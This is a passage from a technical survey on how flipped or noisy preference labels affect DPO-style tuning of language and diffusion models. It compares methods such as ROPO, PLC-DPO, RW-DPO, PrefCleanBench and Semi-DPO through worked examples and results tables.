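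| Reward-model scores | The rejected answer scores higher | Errors that the reward model shares with the annotators |
| An AI judge | The judge prefers the rejected answer | The judge's own biases, and pairs of equally bad answers |

DPO already computes the margin, so using it requires no extra computation. The margin can reveal wrong labels for the same reason that small-loss selection can in image classification. When two responses are close in quality, however, an unexpected label often reflects the annotator's real preference, as the limit on detecting flipped labels implies.

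Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives every token a probability of 50%, the perplexity is 2, and at 25% it is 4. According to *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, PerpCorrect, which Kong and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses the difference in perplexity between the two answers to detect and correct wrong labels. This should catch a garbled answer that was marked as the winner by mistake. "About two minutes" and "About ten minutes" are equally fluent, so the method can find the flipped egg pair only if the model gives the correct cooking time a higher probability. It may also wrongly flag a good answer written in an unusual style.

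FA-DPO, the method in *When Human Preferences Flip*, predicts the flip probability ε of each pair from the lengths of the answers, their probabilities under the policy and the rewards that DPO implies. None of these features depends on which answer the annotator chose. The loss is −log[(1 − ε) σ(m) + ε σ(−m)], which allows for flips as forward correction does, but with a separate ε for each pair. When ε exceeds one half, training pushes the policy towards the rejected answer.

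With 40% of UltraFeedback pairs flipped, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters won 68.5% of comparisons with its starting model when trained with FA-DPO, against 56.1% with DPO. The test favoured FA-DPO because the researchers chose which pairs to flip using a formula of the same form as FA-DPO's, based on the same kinds of features, although they restricted FA-DPO to the length features. Without added flips, a 1-billion-parameter model had almost the same win rate with FA-DPO (66.9%) as with DPO (67.0%).

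### ROPO: discount, then discard

ROPO, by Liang and colleagues, uses the policy's own loss and no outside model. It repeats these steps:

1. Train the policy with a mixture of DPO's logistic loss and the sigmoid loss σ(−m), with 14 times as much weight on the latter.
2. Compute the loss of every pair and drop the 20% with the highest losses.
3. For each dropped pair, have the policy write several new answers to the prompt. Form new pairs in which one of the original answers beats one of the new ones, and add the pair with the lowest loss to the data.

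The mixed loss limits the influence of pairs whose labels strongly contradict the model's preferences. At a margin of −4, a pair has 31% of the influence it had at the start of training, whereas under DPO it has almost twice its starting influence. The mixed loss also makes flipped pairs easier to find. For a Llama 2 model trained on Reddit summaries, 60% of the pairs in the highest-loss fifth were injected flips, compared with about 34% under DPO's loss. Even so, 40% of the pairs that ROPO would discard had not been flipped.

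The third step keeps useful prompts in the data, such as one meant to reduce occupational discrimination. It assumes the original answers are better than the policy's new ones, which may stop being true as the policy improves.

When 40% of the labels were flipped, Mistral-7B trained with ROPO won 75.8% of comparisons with the dataset's preferred summaries, and DPO won 49.6%. However, ROPO also led by 16 points without added flips. An ablation on UltraFeedback, again with 40% flips, measured the effect of each step. DPO scored 82.7%, ROPO's loss alone 86.3%, the loss with filtering 88.1%, and the full method 87.7%. Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part, but here the loss added 3.6 points and filtering added 1.8. The share of pairs to discard is also fixed in advance, so the method can remove too many or too few.

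### One contradicted pair, three corrections

The flipped egg pair lists the two-minute answer as chosen. When the pair's margin is −0.5, the policy gives this recorded preference a probability of σ(−0.5), or 38%, so DPO pushes the policy towards the two-minute answer with a weight of 0.62.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RE-PO*, alternate between two steps. The first estimates how likely each label is to be correct, and the second trains the policy using those probabilities as weights. Suppose the annotator is right 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the egg label is correct with probability

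0.8 × 0.38 / (0.8 × 0.38 + 0.2 × 0.62) = 71%.

The pair then counts as 71% of a vote for the two-minute answer and 29% of a vote for the ten-minute one. The net push is 0.33 towards the two-minute answer. The method also updates its estimate of the annotator's reliability, much as Dawid and Skene's method does, but uses the policy's predictions in place of other annotators' votes.

PLC-DPO, by Cho and colleagues, adds a third possibility, a tie. It first standardises the margin by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. If these are 0.1 and 0.3, the egg pair has z = (−0.5 − 0.1) / 0.3 = −2. The method then scores three states, using the default settings here:

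| State | Score | Egg pair | What training does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | z / 0.55 | −3.64 | Favours the chosen answer |
| Flipped | −z / 0.55 | 3.64 | Favours the rejected answer |
| Tied | −\|z\| / 1.15 | −1.74 | Pulls the margin towards zero |

A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. If the three states start out equally likely, "flipped" gets 99.5%. Even if "clean" started at 80%, "flipped" would get 99%. The final loss mixes this correction with ordinary DPO, and the correction's share rises with the method's confidence, up to 85%. For the egg pair, the share is 84% and the net push is 0.22 towards the ten-minute answer. PLC-DPO uses plain DPO for the first 7% of training because early margins mean little.

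RW-DPO, from *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, gives each pair a reliability weight w and models the probability of the recorded preference as

w σ(m) + (1 − w) σ(−m).

A pair with a weight of 1 is treated as in ordinary DPO, a pair with a weight of 0.5 has no influence, and a pair with a weight of 0 has its preference fully reversed. A penalty on −log w keeps most weights at exactly 1. RW-DPO divides the margin by a robust measure of spread but does not subtract the average, so only pairs that the policy contradicts can lose weight. If the spread is again 0.3, the egg pair has z = −1.67.

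In the language-model experiments, weights start to fall when z drops below −0.85. The update is

w = λ(1 + t) / (2t(1 + λ)),

where t is the size of tanh(z/2), here 0.68, and λ starts at e^0.85 − 1 = 1.34. This gives w = 0.71. As w falls, λ falls too, and repeating the update settles at w = 0.68. The push is then 0.19 towards two minutes, less than a third of DPO's. With these settings no weight can fall below about 0.54, so RW-DPO weakens suspect pairs but never reverses them.

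| Method | Push from the flipped egg pair |
|---|---|
| DPO | 0.62 towards two minutes |
| RE-PO | 0.33 towards two minutes |
| RW-DPO | 0.19 towards two minutes |
| PLC-DPO | 0.22 towards ten minutes |

PLC-DPO does best here because the policy favours the correct answer. If the policy wrongly favoured the two-minute answer and the label were correct, the numbers would be the same with the answers swapped, so PLC-DPO would reinforce the policy's mistake.

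### Tests with injected flips

Cho and colleagues flipped 5–30% of the pairs in UltraFeedback and trained Qwen2.5 1.5B for one pass. A reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, then compared each policy's answers to 80 prompts with those of a policy trained by DPO on unflipped labels:

| Method | 5% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 49.4% | 46.9% | 35.0% | 26.9% |
| RE-PO | 46.9% | 48.1% | 40.6% | 38.8% |
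| ROPO | 55.6% | 55.0% | 65.0% | 56.9% |
| PLC-DPO | 66.9% | 65.6% | 71.3% | 61.9% |

PLC-DPO and ROPO both score highest at 20% flips, probably by chance. A win rate from 80 prompts has a standard error of more than 5 points, and PLC-DPO's results on these prompts had a standard deviation of 7 points across three seeds even without flips. The prompts also suit PLC-DPO. With the same model and no added flips, it won 66.9% of comparisons with DPO on these prompts but only 42.5% on MT-Bench.

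RE-PO's weak results contrast with the gains of up to 7.0% on AlpacaEval 2 that Cao and colleagues report with Mistral and Llama 3 models. In both papers, the new method beat the baselines that its inventors ran.

Results with larger models give some support for PLC-DPO. With 30% of the pairs in two other datasets flipped, Qwen2.5 7B trained with PLC-DPO won 72.3% and 69.5% of comparisons against DPO trained on the same flipped data. ROPO was close behind, at 69.3% and 68.7%. Without added flips, PLC-DPO was about level with DPO on both datasets. Cho and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge answers to 80 prompts from a 7B model trained on UltraFeedback. PLC-DPO's win rate on these prompts was 61.3% according to Claude and 76.9% according to the reward model, so it had an advantage under both judges, though the size differed.

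RW-DPO's test is the Qwen2.5 experiment described earlier. It is more precise, with 2,000 prompts and three seeds, though it uses the same 1.5B model and the same reward model as Cho and colleagues' test. After two passes through about 20,000 pairs, the win rates against DPO on unflipped labels were:

| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
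| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO seem almost unaffected by flipped preferences, whereas plain DPO fell to 34.5% with 30% flipped. After only one training pass, however, flipping 30% lowered PLC-DPO from 48.5% to 32.6% and RW-DPO from 48.8% to 31.6%. The policy may need more training before its margins are informative. The test did not include ROPO or RE-PO.

It is unclear whether either method succeeds by finding the flipped pairs. When recalculated from the final model, PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, exactly what chance would give. RW-DPO did better, with 26%, 43% and 51%, yet the two methods had almost the same win rates. Both also beat DPO when no flips were added. With 30% flipped, both predicted preferences on unseen pairs less accurately than DPO did (about 61% against 65%), although the judge preferred their answers.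 Part of the gain therefore probably comes from some other effect on training, perhaps reducing the influence of pairs that are hard for the policy.

### When is reversing better than removing?

Removing a group of suspect pairs lowers the noise rate if the group contains a larger share of errors than the whole dataset. Reversing them lowers the number of errors only if more than half of them are wrong. RW-DPO's flags on the language model, meaning all pairs with a weight below 1, show how much this matters. They caught about 30% of the flips, along with 11–13% of the correct pairs. Here is what would have happened if a developer had removed or reversed every flagged pair, counting only the injected flips as errors:

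| Flipped pairs | Flags that were right | Noise rate after removing | Noise rate after reversing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 7.9% | 16.6% |
| 20% | 40% | 16.4% | 23.0% |
| 30% | 50% | 25.7% | 30.2% |

Removal helps a little at every noise rate, while reversal hurts in the first two rows and has almost no effect in the third. In simulations where only clear-cut pairs were flipped, 91% of the pairs RW-DPO flagged were indeed flipped, so reversing them would have helped. Language models' margins don't separate flipped pairs from correct ones nearly as well.

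### PrefCleanBench

Yeh and Li compared 13 cleaning methods in PrefCleanBench, using four datasets. They first fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the chosen answers, then trained it with DPO, using either the original or the cleaned data for both steps. The methods fall into these groups:

- **AI judge.** GPT-4o scores both answers, and the method removes or reverses the pair if the rejected one scores higher.
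- **Reward gap.** Eight reward models trained on the dataset itself score each pair, as in the method of Wang and colleagues, and the method acts on the pairs with the lowest gaps.
- **Vote.** Six ready-made reward models vote on each pair. The method acts when all of them, or more than half, contradict the label.
- **Prompt selection.** The method ignores the labels and keeps the 6,000 most complex prompts, or 6,000 diverse ones.
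- **Instruction difficulty.** The method measures how much the prompt helps a language model to predict an answer. It then acts on this score for the chosen answer, or on the difference between the two answers.

The table gives the average score that a separate reward model assigned to the final policy's answers. Scores are comparable only within a column:

| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
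|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| AI judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| AI judge, reverse | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, reverse | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, reverse | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
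| Majority vote, reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Diverse prompts | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |
| Difficulty, remove | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| Difficulty gap, remove | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
| Difficulty gap, reverse | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |

Five methods have both a removal and a reversal version, which gives 20 direct comparisons across the four datasets. Removal scored higher in 16 of them. Compared with no cleaning, removal helped in 13 of the 20 cases and reversal in only 3. One of those 3 gains was negligible, and the other two were on HH-RLHF, probably the noisiest dataset.

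To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Both answers to these prompts were usually generic or made up, so swapping them could not produce a useful example. Some flagged labels were also correct, so reversing them made them wrong.

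Removing pairs by majority vote was the only method that improved all four scores. GPT-4o judged the resulting answers at least as good as those from uncleaned data in 65–77% of cases, so the gains don't depend only on reward models agreeing with one another. Yeh and Li suggest that a committee is more likely than a single judge to remove pairs in which both answers are harmful, because its members disagree about them. But their rule removes a pair only if at least four of the six models contradict the label. If the models chose at random on such pairs, the committee would remove 34% of them and a single judge would remove 50%. The committee's advantage must come from something else, such as better accuracy on other pairs.

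Yeh and Li then tested the majority vote with seven other preference losses and four other base models. The table shows how much removing the flagged pairs changed the average score:

| Model and loss | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | +1.29 | +0.14 | +2.16 | +0.33 |
| Llama 3 8B, CPO | +0.89 | +0.34 | +0.88 | −2.62 |
| Llama 3 8B, SLiC | +1.29 | +0.20 | +1.19 | +0.24 |
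| Llama 3 8B, KTO | +0.36 | +0.03 | −0.46 | +0.07 |
| Llama 3 8B, AOT | +1.31 | +0.15 | +1.52 | +0.39 |
| Llama 3 8B, IPO | +0.93 | +0.29 | +2.40 | +0.18 |
| Llama 3 8B, rDPO | +1.15 | +0.13 | +1.14 | +0.34 |
| Llama 3 8B, ORPO | +0.31 | +2.47 | +0.29 | +0.22 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, DPO | +1.09 | +0.11 | +2.65 | −0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | +1.42 | −0.05 | +1.43 | 0.00 |
| Phi-2, DPO | +0.66 | −0.07 | +1.63 | −0.31 |
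| Llama 3.2 1B, DPO | +1.42 | +0.05 | +2.71 | −0.12 |

The gains on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF are convincing because they recur across models and losses. On UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 the gains are mostly small, and the majority vote did not help most of the other base models. On Llama 3 8B, the majority vote raised the score in 30 of the 32 combinations of loss and dataset, and keeping only complex prompts raised it in 25. Selecting prompts by complexity doesn't use the labels, so better scores after cleaning don't prove that the cleaning removed wrong labels.

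Individual scores also vary too much to rank the methods precisely. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that all six reward models rejected halved the score, but also removing those that only a majority rejected raised it well above the baseline. With the reward-gap method, varying the share of pairs removed from 10% to 40% had no consistent effect. Yeh and Li recommend removing 20–30%, but on UltraFeedback every share they tried gave a lower score than no cleaning.

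### Why PLC-DPO seems to need reversal

By contrast, PLC-DPO's ablation suggests that accounting for flipped labels helps. The full method won an average of 59.0% of comparisons with DPO across four sets of prompts. Without the "flipped" state, the win rate fell to 51.6%. A version that only gave less weight to uncertain pairs won 53.4%. Removing the "tied" state lowered the win rate by only about one percentage point.

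The two results are partly compatible. PrefCleanBench reverses labels permanently before training, while PLC-DPO reverses them partially and can revise the reversal at every step. PLC-DPO also has a "tied" state for pairs in which neither answer is better.

But the ablation is weak evidence that reversal is necessary. It used one small model, and Cho and colleagues chose its four prompt sets because these showed the clearest differences between the versions. On two of the sets they left out, even the full method lost to DPO. RW-DPO also matched PLC-DPO's win rates with settings that can't reverse any pair. For a developer who doesn't know how accurate the flags are, removing suspect pairs or reducing their weight is safer than reversing them.

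### Can a policy confirm its own mistakes?

The main objection to methods based on the margin is that they use the policy to judge the labels it is learning from. If most annotators favour long answers, a loss that gives less weight to labels that conflict with the policy can already ignore correct labels that favour short ones. Reversing those labels strengthens the bias further.

RW-DPO's theoretical guarantees assume that the first fit already points in roughly the right direction. If the flipped labels follow a pattern that pulls the first fit the wrong way, RW-DPO stays close to that wrong answer. In simulations where flips depended on an irrelevant feature, its estimated preference direction was 32 degrees from the true one, hardly better than DPO's 34.

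Cho and colleagues tested PLC-DPO with 20% of the labels flipped. The method put an average weight of 0.47 on "flipped" for injected flips and 0.20 for other pairs, and it ranked a random injected flip as more suspicious than a random other pair 73% of the time. Only 1.9% of the total correction occurred in the first fifth of training, when the policy has learned least. Extending the phase of plain DPO from 7% to 30% of training left the ranking unchanged and raised the average win rate from 71.0% to 73.6%.

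These figures seem to conflict with the finding that PLC-DPO's corrections were applied to flipped pairs no more often than chance. The difference may be due to when the weights were calculated. Cho and colleagues added them up during training, whereas the later study recalculated them from a policy that had seen every label twice and may have memorised many of them.

The results were less reassuring when Cho and colleagues flipped pairs that they describe as hard. The method ranked flips above other pairs only 29% of the time at a 5% flip rate, and 59% at 30%. At the 5% rate, the average weight on "flipped" was 0.07 for the injected flips and 0.28 for the rest, so the method treated the wrong labels as more reliable than the others. Some of the other pairs may also have been wrong, but this can hardly explain so large a difference.

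An outside check compared PLC-DPO's estimates of which labels were wrong with a reward model's preferences on 8,000 unmodified pairs. The pairs PLC-DPO rated as likely mislabelled tended to be those where the reward model preferred the response the label rejected. But the same Skywork reward model also judged most of the win rates, so a bias it shared with PLC-DPO would make both the check and the win rates look good.

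None of these checks shows what happens to sincere minority preferences. On MultiPref, where several people judged each pair, the average weight on "tied" was 0.081 for unanimous pairs, 0.090 for divided ones and 0.100 where most people chose a tie. These differences are too small to protect a pair that people disagree on. A person who consistently prefers short answers gives labels that contradict a policy trained mostly on other people's labels. PLC-DPO would tend to reverse those labels, and ROPO would drop them. Liang and colleagues keep some of DPO's loss in ROPO partly to avoid discriminating against minorities, but they did not test whether this works.

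### Is it better to ask a person again?

Correction during training takes little extra compute. PLC-DPO took no longer per step than DPO, and RW-DPO adds only a short formula for each pair. A committee vote needs more compute because six reward models have to score every pair, and so does ROPO because it has to generate new answers. Human labels cost more, but they add information the policy doesn't have.

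If RW-DPO's results at a 10% flip rate carried over to a dataset of 10,000 pairs, it would flag roughly 1,280 pairs, including 308 of the 1,000 flips. If annotators then checked the flagged pairs without making any mistakes, the noise rate would fall to 6.9%. Checking the same number of random pairs would find only about 128 flips. For relabelling to work better than simply removing the flagged pairs, the checkers have to be more accurate than the original annotators. If they were also wrong on 10% of pairs, relabelling would leave 8.2% of all labels wrong, compared with 7.9% after removal.

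RLTHF, the method of Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, uses this kind of selection while labels are being collected. A language model labels the pairs first, and a reward model trained on those labels helps to find the ones that are probably wrong. People correct a selection of these, and the process repeats. On HH-RLHF and the Reddit summaries, RLTHF matched the results of full human annotation with 6–7% of the human work. That saving is relative to having people label everything, so for a developer who already has human labels, the checks would be extra work.

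Where minority preferences matter, some of the budget should go towards asking the original annotators again, before training reverses or discards their labels.

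## How do wrong labels affect preference tuning of image models?

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with random static and removing a little of it at each step. The early steps mostly settle the layout, and the later ones fill in texture and fine detail. To train the model, developers mix a known amount of static into an existing picture and have the network predict the static from the mixture and a caption. Researchers call this static "noise", a word they also use for wrong labels, but the two are unrelated.

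### From probabilities to denoising errors

DPO needs the probability of each output, but a diffusion model can produce the same image through so many denoising paths that nobody can compute the image's exact probability.

Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues proposed, replaces the probability with a measure of error. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ViPO*, set out the approximation. Add static to a picture x, and let E(x) be the policy's squared error in predicting that static and E₀(x) the reference model's. If E(x) is lower than E₀(x), the policy has become better at restoring this picture, which roughly means that it has become more likely to generate it. Leaving out a weight that depends on the step, the margin is

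m = β · { [E₀(x⁺) − E(x⁺)] − [E₀(x⁻) − E(x⁻)] },

where x⁺ is the chosen picture and x⁻ the rejected one. The loss is −log σ(m), as for text.

Suppose both errors start at 0.1000. After some training, the policy's error is 0.0990 on the chosen picture and 0.1004 on the rejected one. With β = 1,000, the margin is 1,000 × (0.0010 + 0.0004) = 1.4. The multiplier β has to be large because the differences in error are tiny.

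As with text, a pair with a flipped label affects the policy most once the policy has learned the correct preference, and the policy can get worse at restoring both images even as the margin between them grows.

### How users labelled Pick-a-Pic

Many of these experiments use Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset that Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected through a web app. A user types a prompt, sees two pictures, and picks one or declares a tie. After each choice, the app replaces the rejected picture with a new one, until the user changes the prompt. In a pilot, raters agreed more when they saw two pictures and a tie button than when they saw two or four pictures and no tie button.

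The users wanted the pictures for themselves and were not paid. They had to log in with a Gmail or Discord account, and the researchers banned people who judged unreasonably fast. The first version has 583,747 training pairs from 4,375 users and 37,523 prompts, or about 16 pairs per prompt. The winner stays on the screen, so the same picture can appear in several pairs. Noisy votes on those pairs can then imply margins that contradict one another, as described for three answers.

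Kirstain and colleagues tested how well others could predict the users' choices. A correct prediction earned one point, and predicting a tie wrongly, or missing one, earned half a point. PickScore is a scoring model that they trained on the dataset:

| Predictor | Score |
|---|---|
| PickScore | 70.5% |
| Human annotators | 68.0% |
| HPS, trained on other human preferences | 66.7% |
| ImageReward, also trained on human preferences | 61.1% |
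| CLIP-H, which measures how well a picture fits its prompt | 60.8% |
| Aesthetics predictor | 56.8% |
| Random baseline | 56.8% |

The annotators were friends and colleagues of the researchers. Their score of 68% doesn't mean that 32% of the labels are wrong, because only the user knew what the prompt was supposed to produce. Someone who asks for "a dragon" may have a particular dragon in mind.

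### What random flips do

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, flipped some of the labels in the second version of Pick-a-Pic and trained two models with Diffusion-DPO. Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5) is a small, old model, and SDXL is its larger successor. The table shows the average ImageReward score of the resulting pictures, with the share of the improvement over the untuned model that remained:

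| Labels flipped | SD1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | −0.15 | 0.51 |
| 0% | 0.16 (100%) | 0.87 (100%) |
| 10% | 0.05 (65%) | 0.79 (78%) |
| 20% | 0.00 (48%) | 0.70 (53%) |
| 30% | −0.05 (32%) | 0.66 (42%) |

Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe the negative score with 30% of labels flipped as serious deterioration, but it is still better than the untuned model's score. The damage is close to what a weaker training signal would cause. Flipping 10%, 20% and 30% of labels uniformly at random reduces the average gradient at the start of training to 80%, 60% and 40% of its original strength, and the improvement shrinks by similar amounts, somewhat more on SD1.5. If the main effect is that the model moves less far from its starting point, longer training or a smaller β might recover some of the lost improvement.

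The same researchers point out that real errors are unlikely to be this evenly spread. Diffusion models also have two specific problems, both of which can arise even when every user clicked on the picture they preferred.

### One verdict on several qualities

One picture can look better than another but fit the prompt less well. In *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization*, Liang, Yuan and colleagues show two pictures for the prompt "A cat jumps on a dog". The preferred picture has the better arrangement of the animals, but the cat's leg has merged with the dog's body. Diffusion-DPO makes everything about the preferred picture more likely, including the merged leg.

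Suppose the chosen picture has the better texture in 70% of pairs and the worse texture in 30%. Of 100 pairs, 70 push the policy towards good texture and 30 push it away, so the net effect is a push from 40 pairs towards good texture. Flipping 30% of the labels in a dataset about texture alone would have the same effect. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning from Noisy Preferences* that reducing several qualities to one binary label creates opposing gradients of this kind, and they call the result severe label noise.

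Whether a label counts as noise depends on what the developer wants. Suppose users care twice as much about layout as about texture. A developer can't learn this ratio from a pair in which one picture is better on both counts, because that picture would win whatever the weights were. The ratio can be learned only from pairs in which one picture has the better layout and the other has the better texture. The labels on these pairs are correct and particularly informative for a developer who wants to match users' overall preferences, but many of them are wrong for Liang, Yuan and colleagues, who want to improve beauty alone. They could not say how often overall and aesthetic preferences differ, because it is hard to judge beauty separately from layout.

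According to *VIBE* (2026), which describes an image editor tuned with Diffusion-DPO, optimising strongly for beauty can make the editor less faithful to its instructions, and weighted sums of separate scores often fail to reconcile the two aims.

### One verdict on every step

Users judge finished pictures, but training applies their preference at every noise level. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking* that the better of two finished pictures may have been the worse one when both were half-finished. Because the later steps are partly random, the researchers define the quality of a half-finished picture as the average quality of all the finished pictures it could become.

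For example, suppose half-finished picture A is equally likely to lead to a finished picture worth 8 or one worth 2, while half-finished picture B always leads to one worth 4. A is better on average, at 5 against 4. But half the time the user correctly prefers B's finished picture, and training then pushes the policy away from A.

Ren and colleagues describe another problem in D3PO, a variant that trains on the model's own step-by-step paths. At each step, D3PO compares the policy's move on the path to the preferred picture with its move on the path to the rejected one, but the two moves start from different half-finished pictures. If the network responds to both pictures in nearly the same way, the gradient gains an extra term that points towards the rejected picture. Diffusion-DPO adds noise to finished pictures instead of following the model's paths (*Alignment of Diffusion Models*, 2024),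 so Ren and colleagues' proof does not directly apply to it.

TailorPO, the method that Ren and colleagues propose, generates two possible next steps from the same half-finished picture. It estimates the reward of each, trains the policy to prefer the better one and continues from that step. In the example above, this would compare moves by where they are likely to lead instead of by one lucky or unlucky result.

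Step-by-step preference optimisation (SPO), by Liang, Yuan and colleagues, works in a similar way. It generates several candidates from one half-finished picture and uses a separate preference model to pick the best and worst. Candidates that share a starting point have nearly the same layout, so the comparison mostly concerns details. This lets the method learn about beauty from labels that also reflect other qualities.

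However, SPO's preference model also has to be trained. To do this, Liang, Yuan and colleagues added the same static to both pictures in each Pick-a-Pic pair and assumed that the user's preference still held, though step-aware methods are meant to avoid that kind of assumption. SPO also does little to make pictures match the prompt, and it doesn't work with newer "flow matching" models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, whose steps are not random. *A Gradient Guidance Perspective on Stepwise Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models* later found that SPO gives too little weight to the late steps and that its gradient estimates are unstable. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* proposes using a diffusion model as the preference model, since it has already learned to interpret pictures at every level of static.

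### Semi-DPO: keep the agreed labels and replace the rest

Semi-DPO, the method in *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, addresses conflicting qualities and intermediate steps together. Like DivideMix, it keeps the labels that look reliable and treats the other examples as unlabelled:

1. Remove the ties from the second version of Pick-a-Pic, which leaves 851,293 pairs.
2. Score both pictures in each pair with five models: PickScore, HPS v2, CLIP, an aesthetics predictor and ImageReward. If all five agree with the user, the label counts as clean. This happens for 176,999 pairs, or 21%.
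3. Train a first policy on the clean pairs with ordinary Diffusion-DPO.
4. For every other pair, discard the user's label and compute the policy's margin at each level of static. The sign gives the new label for that step, and the size shows how confident the policy is. Use the label only if the confidence exceeds a threshold, which varies over the steps because accuracy does.
5. Train again on the clean pairs and the confident new labels together, then repeat from step 4.

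In the cat-and-dog pair, the policy might favour the first picture at the early steps, which determine the layout, and the second at the late steps, which determine the details. At the steps in between, the margin might be too small to use. The single contradictory label then becomes one label for the early steps and another for the late steps, which don't conflict because they apply to different steps.

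Some of the 79% of pairs that fail the test are labelled correctly. Even if every user label were correct, five models that each independently agreed with 73% of the labels would all agree with the user on only 0.73⁵, or 21%, of the pairs. The real models don't err independently, but the calculation shows that requiring unanimity is a very strict filter, so the failure rate is a poor estimate of the noise rate.

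### Where Semi-DPO leads and where it does not

The table compares Semi-DPO with Diffusion-DPO on SDXL, using figures from Liu, Li and colleagues. GenEval checks whether pictures contain the right objects, in the right numbers, colours and positions. T2I-CompBench++ tests similar skills with more complicated prompts:

| Test | Diffusion-DPO | Semi-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 58.0 | 58.4 |
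| GenEval, two objects | 82.6 | 80.8 |
| GenEval, colour of a given object | 18.6 | 22.0 |
| T2I-CompBench++, colour | 0.694 | 0.662 |
| T2I-CompBench++, shape | 0.531 | 0.508 |
| T2I-CompBench++, texture | 0.613 | 0.573 |
| T2I-CompBench++, positions in two dimensions | 0.215 | 0.213 |
| T2I-CompBench++, positions in three dimensions | 0.369 | 0.372 |
| T2I-CompBench++, numbers | 0.530 | 0.541 |
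| T2I-CompBench++, complex prompts | 0.353 | 0.373 |

Semi-DPO is behind on four of the seven T2I-CompBench++ measures. One of these is texture, although the method is meant to separate qualities such as texture from the overall judgement of an image. On the smaller SD1.5, Semi-DPO has a clearer lead, scoring 47.3 on GenEval against 43.0 for Diffusion-DPO and 43.7 for a related method, Diffusion-KTO. But Diffusion-KTO is still better at colours (79.8 against 77.9) and positions (7.0 against 6.0). The claim that Semi-DPO is the best method is therefore true of overall scores but not of every quality.

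The repeated training accounts for much of the gain in reward-model scores. The policy trained only on clean pairs had an ImageReward score of 0.569. One round of new labels raised it to 0.798, and a second round to 0.816. The score from MPS, a preference model outside the committee, rose from 13.04 to 13.50 and then 13.51, so there was little left to gain after two rounds.

### Does the committee choose easy pairs and favour itself?

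One objection to requiring unanimous agreement is that it selects easy pairs. If five models with different strengths all rank the same picture higher, that picture is probably better in most respects, so the clean set contains few of the trade-offs that users care about. A policy can also learn too little from easy pairs. When Li, Wu and colleagues shuffled the rejected pictures to make pairs that were trivial to tell apart, the policy quickly became confident but learned only superficial differences.

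The large gain from the second stage of Semi-DPO fits this objection, since it shows that training on the clean pairs alone left much to learn. But the labels for the harder pairs come from a policy first trained on the easy ones. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) warns that such self-training can confirm a model's own mistakes. It also points out that errors in machine-made labels are usually biased in a consistent direction. For instance, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL gave less weight to photographic realism than people did, even when the prompt asked for a "hyper-detailed" picture.

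Another objection is that developers score the final pictures with the same models that chose the training labels. An ablation of the committee offers a partial test. Liu, Li and colleagues added one model at a time and trained only on the pairs that all the members agreed on:

| Committee | ImageReward score | PickScore | MPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP and aesthetics | 0.417 | 21.10 | 10.40 |
| With HPS | 0.469 | 21.14 | 10.45 |
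| With ImageReward | 0.499 | 21.13 | 10.48 |
| With PickScore | 0.563 | 21.15 | 10.55 |

The gains are not just a result of each model giving higher scores to the kind of image it voted for. If that were the main cause, adding ImageReward should have raised the ImageReward score the most, but it raised it by 0.030, compared with 0.052 for adding HPS and 0.064 for adding PickScore. The MPS score also kept rising, although MPS was not one of the voting models. The gains could still reflect biases that all of these models share, including MPS.

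Another concern is that PickScore, a member of the committee, may have memorised some of the labels it checks, since it was trained on the first version of Pick-a-Pic. The effect is probably small, because Kirstain and colleagues trained it on about 512,000 pairs (4,000 steps with batches of 128), which is less than one pass through the data.

GenEval is a better check than any reward model because it tests whether a picture contains what the prompt describes. On GenEval, Semi-DPO beats Diffusion-DPO by 4.3 points with SD1.5 but by only 0.4 with SDXL. The evidence that the committee finds better labels is therefore good for SD1.5, the smaller model, but weak for SDXL.

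### Voting without the users

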